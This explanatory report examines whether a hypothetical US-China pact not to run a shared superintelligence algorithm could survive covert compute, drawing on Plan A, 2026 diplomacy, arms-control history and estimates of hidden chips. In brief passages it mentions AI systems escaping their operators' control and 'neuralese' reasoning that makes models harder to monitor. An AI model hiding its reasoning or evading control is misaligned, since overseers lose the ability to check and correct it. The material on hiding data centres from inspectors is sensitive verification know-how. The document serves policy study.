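# Could a US-China agreement to share a powerful AI algorithm hold if each side could run it in secret?

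## The question and its background

Suppose that the United States and China both know a method for building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and have agreed not to use it. Each also owns AI chips that the other has never seen, enough to use the method. Neither government can tell whether the other is keeping its word, and both know this. Whether such an agreement could last is an open question.

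The case is hypothetical, since neither government has announced such an algorithm and the two have made no such agreement. It matters because proposals for a US-China agreement on AI tend to rely on chips, which inspectors can count. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and the largest stocks sit in data centres that are hard to overlook. An algorithm that needed only a few chips would remove most of that advantage, and each government would have to rely mostly on its opinion of the other. The question came up in this form in July 2026, in an online discussion of a proposal called Plan A.

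### Algorithms, models and compute

An algorithm here means the method developers use to train and run an AI system. It consists of the network's design, the training procedure and the many tricks that make both work. Because all of this is information, a few people who understand it can leave with much of it in their heads, and no inspector can take it back.

Developers train a model by applying the algorithm to data on a large number of chips. The trained model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights has a working system and can skip the training. But the file is large, which makes it easier to guard than an idea. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan under which the data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that smuggling the weights out over the network would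 take decades.

Compute means the chips available to a project and the work they can do. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it. Training occupies a large number of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips per copy, but each additional copy needs its own share for as long as it runs. Developers can often use the same chips for training and then for running copies. In a hypothetical case, if a project trains its model on 50,000 chips and each copy needs ten, the project can run 5,000 copies soon after training ends. The size of a government's hidden stock of chips therefore limits both how quickly it can train a forbidden system and how many copies it can run.

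A government that has the algorithm but no weights must first train a model, and the other side may notice during that time, whereas a government that has stolen the weights can start at once. Here both sides have the algorithm, so a "secret run" normally begins with hidden training. The length of that training depends on the algorithm. An efficient one would yield superintelligence on far less compute than today's leading systems use, and the more efficient it is, the fewer chips a government would have to hide.

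### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group that became known in 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which the race to build superintelligence ends badly. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, Plan A. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents Plan A as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

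The story starts in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming AI releases convinces Washington that it is losing control of the situation. Analysts keep warning that China would carry on if America slowed down alone, so the president offers Beijing a joint regime. The six authors consider it plausible that Beijing would accept. In Alexander's account, China has similar worries about the speed of change and the risk of catastrophe, and because it is behind, it would gain from an agreement that forced the two countries to stay level.

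Neither government trusts the other in this scenario. The authors accordingly looked for a deal that would be worth having even for a side that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. It has three main elements:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design such chips and few factories make them, and all of these are in the United States, in China or in states that depend closely on one of the two.
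- They establish where the existing chips are. Large data centres give themselves away by their size and their power demand, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to most of the rest. The authors expect to trace 98.5 per cent of all chips in this way.
- They move these chips into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other side install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them. The devices are not ready yet. Alexander puts the time needed to develop them at one to two years.

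Chips that a government has reported and opened to inspection in this way are its declared compute, and any it has kept back are its covert compute.

With the chips under supervision, AI development continues at a controlled pace. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Research is open; Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. The authors do not assume that such AI systems would be trustworthy, so they rely on containment in guarded data centres, where other AI systems and human monitors watch what each system does. Inside these limits the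 systems work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. No one builds a superintelligence until the systems have solved this problem to everyone's satisfaction.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait longer. The first is that treaties tend to fall apart. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in 2026. Two further reasons bear directly on the shared algorithm. One is that a government that had hidden the untraced 1.5 per cent of its chips could use them to train a dangerous military AI, though the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The other is that chips and algorithms would keep improving, so work that now requires a city-sized data centre might one day run on equipment that a university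 can afford. At that point, Alexander writes, "trustless deals become impossible", because anybody could be hiding a few supercomputers.

The plan's supporters concede this difficulty and hope to finish before algorithms become efficient enough for the hidden chips to matter. They want companies to improve their models mainly by adding chips, since better methods would also help a covert project. But algorithms could reach that point sooner than they hope. The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode, set in 2031, in which researchers discover a way for models to keep learning after release. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly. Chinese regulators are not very worried, but American regulators and outside risk assessors are alarmed. In the scenario's own words, the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.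 A later ban could not undo this, because the people running the covert project would already have read the research.

### The exchange about secret runs

One commenter in the online discussion of Plan A argued that its limits on giant data centres would only buy time. Researchers who may publish freely will probably find and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware, the commenter wrote, and tens of thousands of people could then be able to build one. The commenter proposed allowing only people with a security clearance to have access to advanced AI knowledge and making it a serious crime to pass it on, much as American law already restricts what experts may publish about nuclear weapons and military radar. Chinese officials and researchers would be permanently present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that Beijing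 would not see the plan as a bid for American supremacy.

A second commenter pointed out that the exchange of staff would guarantee that both governments learn of any very efficient algorithm as soon as it exists. Both can also probably assemble more expertise and more hidden compute than any private group. Each could then secretly break the deal and run a large number of superintelligences. The commenter asked what would make the two governments keep the deal once such an algorithm existed, and offered two possible answers.

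According to the first, each government considers the system so dangerous that it refuses to run it, even though the other could be running it in secret. The questioner did not rule this out but called it a much higher bar than signing the deal. This seems right. A government can sign an inspected agreement out of fear of its rival alone, because its rival gives up the same things. To refrain when nobody is checking, it has to fear the system itself more than it fears falling behind.

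The second answer is that the agreement would not be stable. Both governments will eventually launch their systems, and keeping the algorithm secret from the public only gains time for alignment research and keeps lone attackers from getting it.

The commenter who had proposed secrecy replied only to the second answer. The commenter wrote that it would be better if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, because this would delay human extinction, but that extinction would still follow within three years with a probability of 95 per cent. This figure is one person's judgement, given without a calculation. Other participants thought a breakthrough on modest hardware was unlikely, arguing that most advances in algorithms help only at large scale. Nobody in the exchange answered the question about the two governments. That question also applies to the original Plan A, because under open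 research both governments would know the algorithm, along with everyone else.

### What "stable" means

Here, an agreement not to run the algorithm is stable if, for each government, refraining has at least as high an expected value as running it secretly. Each government calculates both values using its own *q*, the probability it assigns to the other side keeping its promise.

Under this definition, whether the agreement holds depends heavily on what each side believes about the other. If Beijing comes to suspect that Washington has started a secret run, Beijing's *q* falls and it may decide to break the agreement, even though Washington has started no such run. An agreement can fail this way even when both governments want to keep it. The definition also explains why inspections matter so much in arms control. They make cheating riskier for the inspected side and give the inspecting side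 grounds for a higher *q*. Covert compute weakens both effects.

A situation can be stable in this sense and still be unsafe. Two governments that are both secretly running superintelligences, for example, may have no reason to change course. Stability can also be temporary, because a government that is better off holding back this year may be better off running the algorithm secretly once chips are cheaper.

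The argument that the agreement must break down depends on several premises. The first is that both governments know the algorithm well enough to use it. A written description may not be enough if success also depends on large collections of training data or the practical experience of particular teams. The second is that each government can hide enough compute. The amount needed depends on the algorithm, since 1.5 per cent of a country's chips may be far too little for one and ample for another.

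The remaining premise, that a secret run would benefit the government that attempts it, rests on three assumptions. The run must stay hidden until it is too late for the other side to respond. Its result must be decisive, even against a rival who may be doing the same thing. The government must also keep control of the system it builds. If it expects to lose control, meaning that the system pursues its own ends and its operators cannot stop it, it gains nothing from a secret run, however well it hides the chips.

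The premises can cause trouble even if they hold for only one side, because one government that expects to gain from a secret run is enough to break the agreement. False premises matter too if a government believes them. If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing has a large hidden stock of chips and would use it, Washington's *q* is still low.

### US-China talks on AI up to December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement to share AI algorithms, but they have begun a dialogue on AI, which started slowly. Officials from both countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of talks was due to follow, but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that it never reached the agenda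 after the second Trump administration took office.

President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 ended the standstill. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on the matter, said its purpose was to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Fudan University's analysis, this shifts attention from the two states' rivalry to a threat they share. The shift matters for the question of secret runs because each government can help counter terrorists and criminals with powerful AI without opening its own programmes to inspection. Bessent's description does not cover secret runs by either government.

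Chinese specialists have suggested a wider agenda. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views from the days around the summit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to assess cross-border risks together, including loss of control over AI agents. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, warned that this could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. These statements are not official policy, but they suggest that some people in Beijing share the fear on which the questioner's first answer depends. But Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow technical exchanges. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept review procedures defined by the United States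 alone. Any system of mutual audits would have to address that objection.

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they began about four months after it. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade consultations, the state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to the United States that same week. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *Urgent* (2026) that at the end of the visit the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report with the same points. On 11 November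 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent's statement that the new dialogue was under way.

An incident channel could help if one side misread an accident as an attack. But it falls far short of joint control of chips, let alone algorithms, and in May 2026 the two governments could not settle even an ordinary chip sale. The US Commerce Department had reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden back doors. Fudan University reports that Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog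 it".

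## What sharing an algorithm does and whether it can be verified

A government can refuse to ship chips such as the H200, or count the ones it ships. Once a rival understands an algorithm, the government can't withhold it or count the copies. How much the government gives away depends on whether it explains the algorithm, hands over a trained model, or lets the other side use a system that both governments supervise.

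### An algorithm, a model or access

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares what a thief gains from a stolen algorithm and from stolen weights. The comparison applies equally when the algorithm or weights are shared willingly. Someone who understands a better training method can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to different chips. The recipient of an algorithm therefore needs nothing further from the giver. The method is worth little without chips, data and skilled engineers, but the United States and China have all of these.

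A country that shares an algorithm cannot take it back. Some methods run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences and can be just as valuable. The experts whom RAND consulted thought that the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Inspectors can seal chips or watch a crew destroy them, but they cannot count the people in Beijing who understand a method. A method does lose its advantage as better ones appear. According to RAND, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But an algorithm that yields superintelligence stays dangerous even after somebody finds a better one.

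A government that receives a trained model's weights can immediately run the model on its own chips and adjust it with further training. It cannot easily build the next generation from the weights, although they reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The giver cannot take the copy back, but a receiver that has only the weights falls behind again when the giver trains a stronger model.

If the countries share only access, the model stays where it is. Users in both countries send requests to a jointly supervised data centre and receive answers. They keep the answers, which may include weapon designs or computer code, but they can't use the system once the connection ends. Access is therefore the only one of the three that a government can withdraw. It is also the easiest to verify, because the chips are in a known place. But whoever controls the building can lock the other side out.

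### The argument for sharing

The best-known case for sharing is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, an essay by Goldstein and Salib (2025) for the website Lawfare. They argue that ordinary disarmament would not work for AI. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up medical advances, new technology and a great deal of income. They therefore call AI disarmament "a nonstarter" and look for a way both countries could have the technology without fighting over it.

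The argument for sharing is that both sides can use the same model without interfering with each other, and copying it costs almost nothing. The leader can therefore close the gap at any moment by handing over its model. If it always does so, neither side gains a decisive military advantage from having the best AI, so there is less reason to race. The side that is behind also loses its reason to attack before the leader finishes. Both can then slow down and spend more on safety, because caution no longer lets the other pull ahead.

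The claim about copying is right about the file, but running the copies takes chips, so sharing everything that is free to copy can still leave one side far ahead. Goldstein and Salib recognise that a country with 10,000 times less compute for running models would have 10,000 times fewer copies at work, so they want the two countries to split this compute roughly equally.

It is less clear that closing the gap would calm the race. Sharing ends the contest if the two governments are competing for the better model. But if they are competing to be the first to run superintelligence on a large scale, sharing the algorithm leaves them evenly matched, and even a short head start could decide the outcome. They can both slow down only if each can see that the other has done so.

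Plan A makes a similar argument about companies, where it is more convincing. Its example is "neuralese", AI reasoning that takes place in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Neuralese might make models more capable, but it would make them harder to monitor. Each company now has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does. If every competitor could see the results immediately, a company would give up safety and gain very little. It would still benefit until the others copied it, and that may be long enough for a government that wants a military advantage.

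### Keeping the best version

Goldstein and Salib themselves raise the main objection, which is that a country could develop a better model in secret and share an inferior version. The receiver can test the shared version, but no test of it will show whether the giver has something better. RAND's researchers point out that some training tricks leave no trace an outsider could detect. The agreement also makes verification harder because both governments have promised not to run the algorithm, so neither can confirm at full scale that its own version works.

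The Lawfare essay by Goldstein and Salib proposes a joint laboratory called OpenSeek, named for an imagined merger of companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would offer the highest pay, and both governments would put their AI investments into it until it had the most compute in the world. Researchers from the two countries would work side by side, and part of its purpose would be to spread the ideas that companies try to keep from leaking. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. As long as the laboratory remained the best in the world, each government would know that it was at the frontier without having to trust what the other said.

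OpenSeek, the joint laboratory, would make cheating harder, because a secret project would have to do without many of the best researchers, and their absence from the laboratory might attract attention. But this reassures each side only if the laboratory is ahead of any secret project, and nobody inside it can establish that. Suppose that Beijing lets its researchers bring home everything they learn at OpenSeek and has a small team in another city work on improvements that it never reports. The team starts from the laboratory's level, so a single good idea puts it ahead. The laboratory's larger size protects against this while progress requires enormous amounts of compute, but it protects much less once an efficient algorithm exists. OpenSeek would also be meant to build powerful AI and give it to both countries. Goldstein and Salib do not propose that the two governments own such a system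 and leave it switched off.

Plan A proposes Total Research Transparency, which would let outsiders watch the research while it happens, so that nobody has to trust a handover. Developers would train new models and run experiments only in special research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would ensure that the companies log their work. Code, instructions to the models and the models' written reasoning would go into one database. Weights and some of the data and settings would go into another, which no human could view directly. The data centre could send out only about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for this capacity, and a copy of everything sent out would go into a public archive. Anybody could buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models.

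On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares total transparency with current practice. For a recent report on the risks at leading companies, METR had to decide in advance which questions to ask and show why each one mattered. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. In one exercise inside a company, a single METR employee spent three weeks hiding what he was learning from his manager. With total transparency, outsiders could check directly whether a company was following a rule. The researcher acknowledges that the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

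This is a good answer to the objection about inferior versions for work on declared compute. Finding a new algorithm usually takes many experiments, and if almost all chips are in the research data centres, almost all experiments happen there too. The answer does not cover a government team that gets an idea from the public archive and tests it on undeclared chips. How much such a team could achieve depends on how many chips it has and how many the idea needs.

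Transparency would also supply a covert team with ideas. Plan A estimates, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under its proposal, and that about 14 per cent would leak even if researchers had to live inside a sealed site. Plan A accepts the larger leak because it considers bad regulation a greater worry than covert projects, and it hopes the two governments will stop dangerous methods before anyone develops them.

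That requires a timely decision, and one critic objected that the plan has no procedure for making one. In the continual-learning episode, the American president calls Xi, the two threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The AI Futures Project replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and that it would gladly adopt a better one. For a shared algorithm, the delay matters more than how the leaders treat each other, because the method is already public by the time they talk.

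### Two governments that could break out

Sharing has a drawback even when both sides do it honestly. If only Washington has the algorithm and it shares it with Beijing, either country can then attempt a breakout, meaning a secret run that becomes decisive before the other side responds. Goldstein and Salib count this equality as a gain because neither country could dominate the other, but it also means that two countries, rather than one, could violate an agreement not to run the algorithm.

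Suppose, for illustration, that any government with the algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the agreement. If two governments have it and decide independently, the chance that at least one breaks the agreement is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. To bring the total back to 10 per cent, sharing would have to reduce each government's chance of cheating to about 5 per cent. It might do that if governments cheat mainly because they fear being behind. But the two decisions would not be independent, because a government that suspects its rival is more likely to start a run of its own, and sharing gives each more reason to be suspicious.

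Keeping the algorithm secret is also risky. The country without it might attack the one that has it, as Goldstein and Salib fear, or might steal it. RAND's researchers consider strong protection against theft possible but very disruptive. It would involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and companies might need the state's help. A leading country that cannot keep the algorithm secret may therefore prefer to share it while it can still get something in return.

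### Technology in exchange for restraint

Governments have made such trades before. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses this bargain as the basis for a formal model of an AI race.

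In the model, two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader is *G* units ahead. In every period, a state can do research, which reduces its payoff by 1 and has a fixed probability of discovering one more unit. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Before and after that point, the states split the benefit of ordinary AI knowledge that both have, while a state that is ahead keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows.

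Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one unit of older knowledge, so the gap stays at *G*. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and they race. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge for free, the leader is certain to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one side does research. Sharing knowledge often works where paying the laggard to stop would fail. A leader that only paid would move so far ahead that it could stop paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Sharing older knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

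Whether the two sides accept the agreement depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the lead is small, the laggard would rather try to win. If it is large, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. In a worked example with high stakes, the agreement holds only when the leader is exactly two units ahead. The laggard defects when the lead is one unit, and the leader defects when it is three.

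Stafford and Trager also model a case in which the laggard can do research in secret and only an accident would reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader expects this and never agrees to share. For others, the agreement holds without any monitoring of the laggard, for example if transformative AI is probably many periods away or if accidents are very likely or very harmful.

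The history of the treaty gives the model some support. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and many other states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The negotiators then added guarantees on civilian technology. Article IV commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Scholars disagree about whether this was a true bargain. Swango, cited by Stafford and Trager, argues that Washington did not commit itself to helping the states that renounced weapons and was willing to help some that had not signed. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the states that renounced weapons. Some studies find that states which received civilian help were more likely to pursue the bomb, but one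 of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

The nuclear bargain is a poor model for sharing a superintelligence algorithm. Civilian and military nuclear knowledge overlap, but a state with a reactor still has to take further steps to build a weapon, and inspectors know what those steps look like. A state that receives the algorithm already has the thing it promises not to use, and needs only enough chips to run it.

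A deal to share the algorithm also wouldn't meet the model's conditions. In the model, the leader stays ahead and never shares the decisive discovery. Sharing the algorithm would reduce the gap to zero, and in the worked example the laggard already defects at a gap of one, although two equal rivals need a separate model. The model's leader can also punish cheating by withholding the next piece of knowledge, but a government that has shared the decisive algorithm has little left to withhold. Finally, the bargain in the model could survive secret research when transformative AI was a long way off, whereas a government that already has the algorithm may be one training run away from transformative AI.

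Sharing access to AI systems would suit the agreement better than sharing the algorithm. The two governments could let each other use jointly supervised systems, below the level of superintelligence, and cut off whichever side broke the rules. The threat would be credible because access, unlike a shared algorithm, can be withdrawn. It might not be enough, since a government that believes it can secretly build a superintelligence would not much mind losing a weaker system.

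### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

Leaders have discussed sharing a decisive military technology with their main rival at least once, when President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 to negotiate deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Reagan was also pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and then block the retaliation.

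Reagan responded to this fear by offering to share the shield. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of the first afternoon, he offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the "benefits" of strategic defence in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles. The next morning he went further and offered a binding treaty to share any research that showed promise for defence, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that America would do this out of self-interest, because if everybody had the technology "it would be a threat to no one". Goldstein and Salib make much the same argument about AI.

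Gorbachev told Reagan at the end of the first afternoon that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so giving away high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

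This doubt was reasonable because SDI was still at the research stage. Reagan was promising something that did not yet exist and that later presidents would have had to deliver. The National Security Archive (2006), which published the American and Soviet records together and found no direct contradictions between them, expects that if Gorbachev had accepted, Reagan would have faced a "firestorm" of opposition from the American military and foreign policy establishment, but overwhelming public support. Nobody knows whether the establishment or the public would have prevailed.

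Gorbachev wanted to limit what the Americans did, so he asked both sides to commit for ten years to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and to keep SDI work inside laboratories. He argued that when nuclear arsenals were shrinking, neither side should be able to act "behind the back of the other". Reagan refused. In an extract from the Soviet transcript of the last session, which the National Security Archive also holds, Gorbachev asks whether the Americans deliberately left laboratories out of their text, and Reagan says they did. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". The summit ended without an agreement, but the sharing offer alone cannot explain the failure, because the two sides also disagreed about the treaty itself.

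In *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*, Reagan called the missile shield a guarantee against cheating, with which the two countries "wouldn't have to be suspiciously watching each other". If both sides had owned a working shield, it might have protected each of them from missiles the other had hidden. A shared algorithm, by contrast, gives each side the means to cheat, so Reagan had the easier case in this respect.

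Washington and Beijing would avoid part of Gorbachev's problem because each would already have the algorithm. But his doubts about sharing would return with every later improvement. Rubio's remark about selling chips to a country that could "leapfrog" America suggests that Chinese officials would have a complaint like Gorbachev's about the milk factories. Like him, they would probably want a limit on physical work that outsiders had some chance of observing, which for an algorithm means a limit on chips.

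## How much computing power a government could hide

An agreement that limits chips works only as well as each side's count of the other's chips. The commenter who asked about secret runs assumed that each government could run the algorithm on hardware the other would not find, but that assumption needs testing.

A government could obtain the compute for a secret run in three ways. It could set aside existing chips before the agreement starts and not declare them. It could make new chips in an unreported factory. Or it could use declared chips for forbidden work despite inspections, which would require no hidden hardware.

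### Chips set aside before the agreement

Plan A estimates that Beijing would acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that Beijing diverts chips competently, starting one year before the agreement, and that Washington carries out Plan A's checks competently. The range is an 80 per cent interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Around the time of publication, the median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. That median does not allow for the chance that Washington finds the chips later.

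The scenario itself uses a smaller number, giving its covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or one in every 400 of the world's some 200 million. The authors' interval works out to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of the same total. The 1.5 per cent of untraced chips in *Introducing Plan A* is just above the top of that interval, so it describes a bad case rather than their central guess.

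Washington might notice that some chips were missing but be unable to prove where they were. The estimate would count those chips as hidden, because Washington would lack "unambiguous evidence", but its suspicion would still lower *q*, its confidence in Beijing's promise.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, uses chip production figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder as well, leaving roughly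 a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

This rough bound could be too high or too low. The missing chips surely do not all belong to one government, so the largest hidden stock may be far smaller. It could also be larger, because the location of a chip can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that hold only 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch included only sites it could confirm from public sources. A government with enough influence over a known owner could have that company report fewer chips than it has, and those chips would not be among the missing million.

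### Chips smuggled into China

American export controls show how well anyone tracks chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

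Smugglers leave few records, so Epoch estimated the amount of smuggled computing power in two ways. It first collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had left the legal supply chain. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting hardware worth 2.5 billion dollars through a front company. Across all the cases, the alleged smuggling totals nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to cover undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, most likely about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This produced an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

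For the other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reasonably close, though each has a very wide interval. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the ChinaTalk newsletter in April 2026, puts the smuggled total at 452,000, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its median for 2025 alone was initially 240,000, but rose 30% to 312,000 after the indictment in the Supermicro case became public.

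Three per cent of the world's compute is more than twice the top of Plan A's interval. But the comparison is unfair to Plan A, because Beijing does not help enforce the export controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. American rules require exporters to trace the final users, but C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, finds in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that enforcement gaps remain. Under an agreement, inspectors would work in the country where the chips end up. The smuggled chips are also spread among many buyers, so Beijing would have to gather them before using them for a single project.

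The smuggled chips, however, are already in China. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that investigators who rely on financial and supply-chain records may miss them. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips exceeds the whole covert stock in the Plan A scenario, so Beijing might have a large undocumented reserve before it diverted any other chips. By 2029 the smuggled chips would be old, and they would make up only a third of one per cent of the scenario's 200 million chips. That small share is reassuring if a secret project has to keep pace with the rest of the world, but much less so if the algorithm needs only a fixed number of chips. Barnett makes the same point about unmonitored training runs in general.

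### Finding the buildings

Whether chips stay out of sight depends partly on how many of them stand in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of four sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Constant power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Satellites detect it reliably; hiding it is difficult, but nobody can rule it out |
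| 10,000 | about 10 MW | The same equipment, on a building of only about 2,000 square metres | Mostly detectable if the owner makes no effort to hide it |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | No distinguishing feature |

Satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four is a very small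 sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than anyone has found with public data.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw almost the same power at three in the morning as at noon, whereas most commercial buildings do not. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. That is probably too low, but investigators could still work through a list of that size. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres among millions of other customers with similar demand. Some other businesses also draw steady power, including cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these, the largest of which can draw up to 500 megawatts.

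The two kinds of evidence also differ in who can collect them. The United States can photograph Chinese buildings from orbit without China's permission. Aircraft would provide much sharper pictures, including from the side, but China can close its airspace. Electricity records are useful only if the utilities hand them over, and a cheating government would be unlikely to make them do so.

Better hardware will weaken the evidence from both cooling and power. In an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) report that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five years at this rate, the same computing work would need about a tenth of the power, so a 10-megawatt building could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The sizes in the table are therefore too optimistic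 for an agreement that begins around 2030.

### Tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should follow the chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Their main reason is that developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more than a single large site. They think a state could probably hide each of these clusters if it had the chips.

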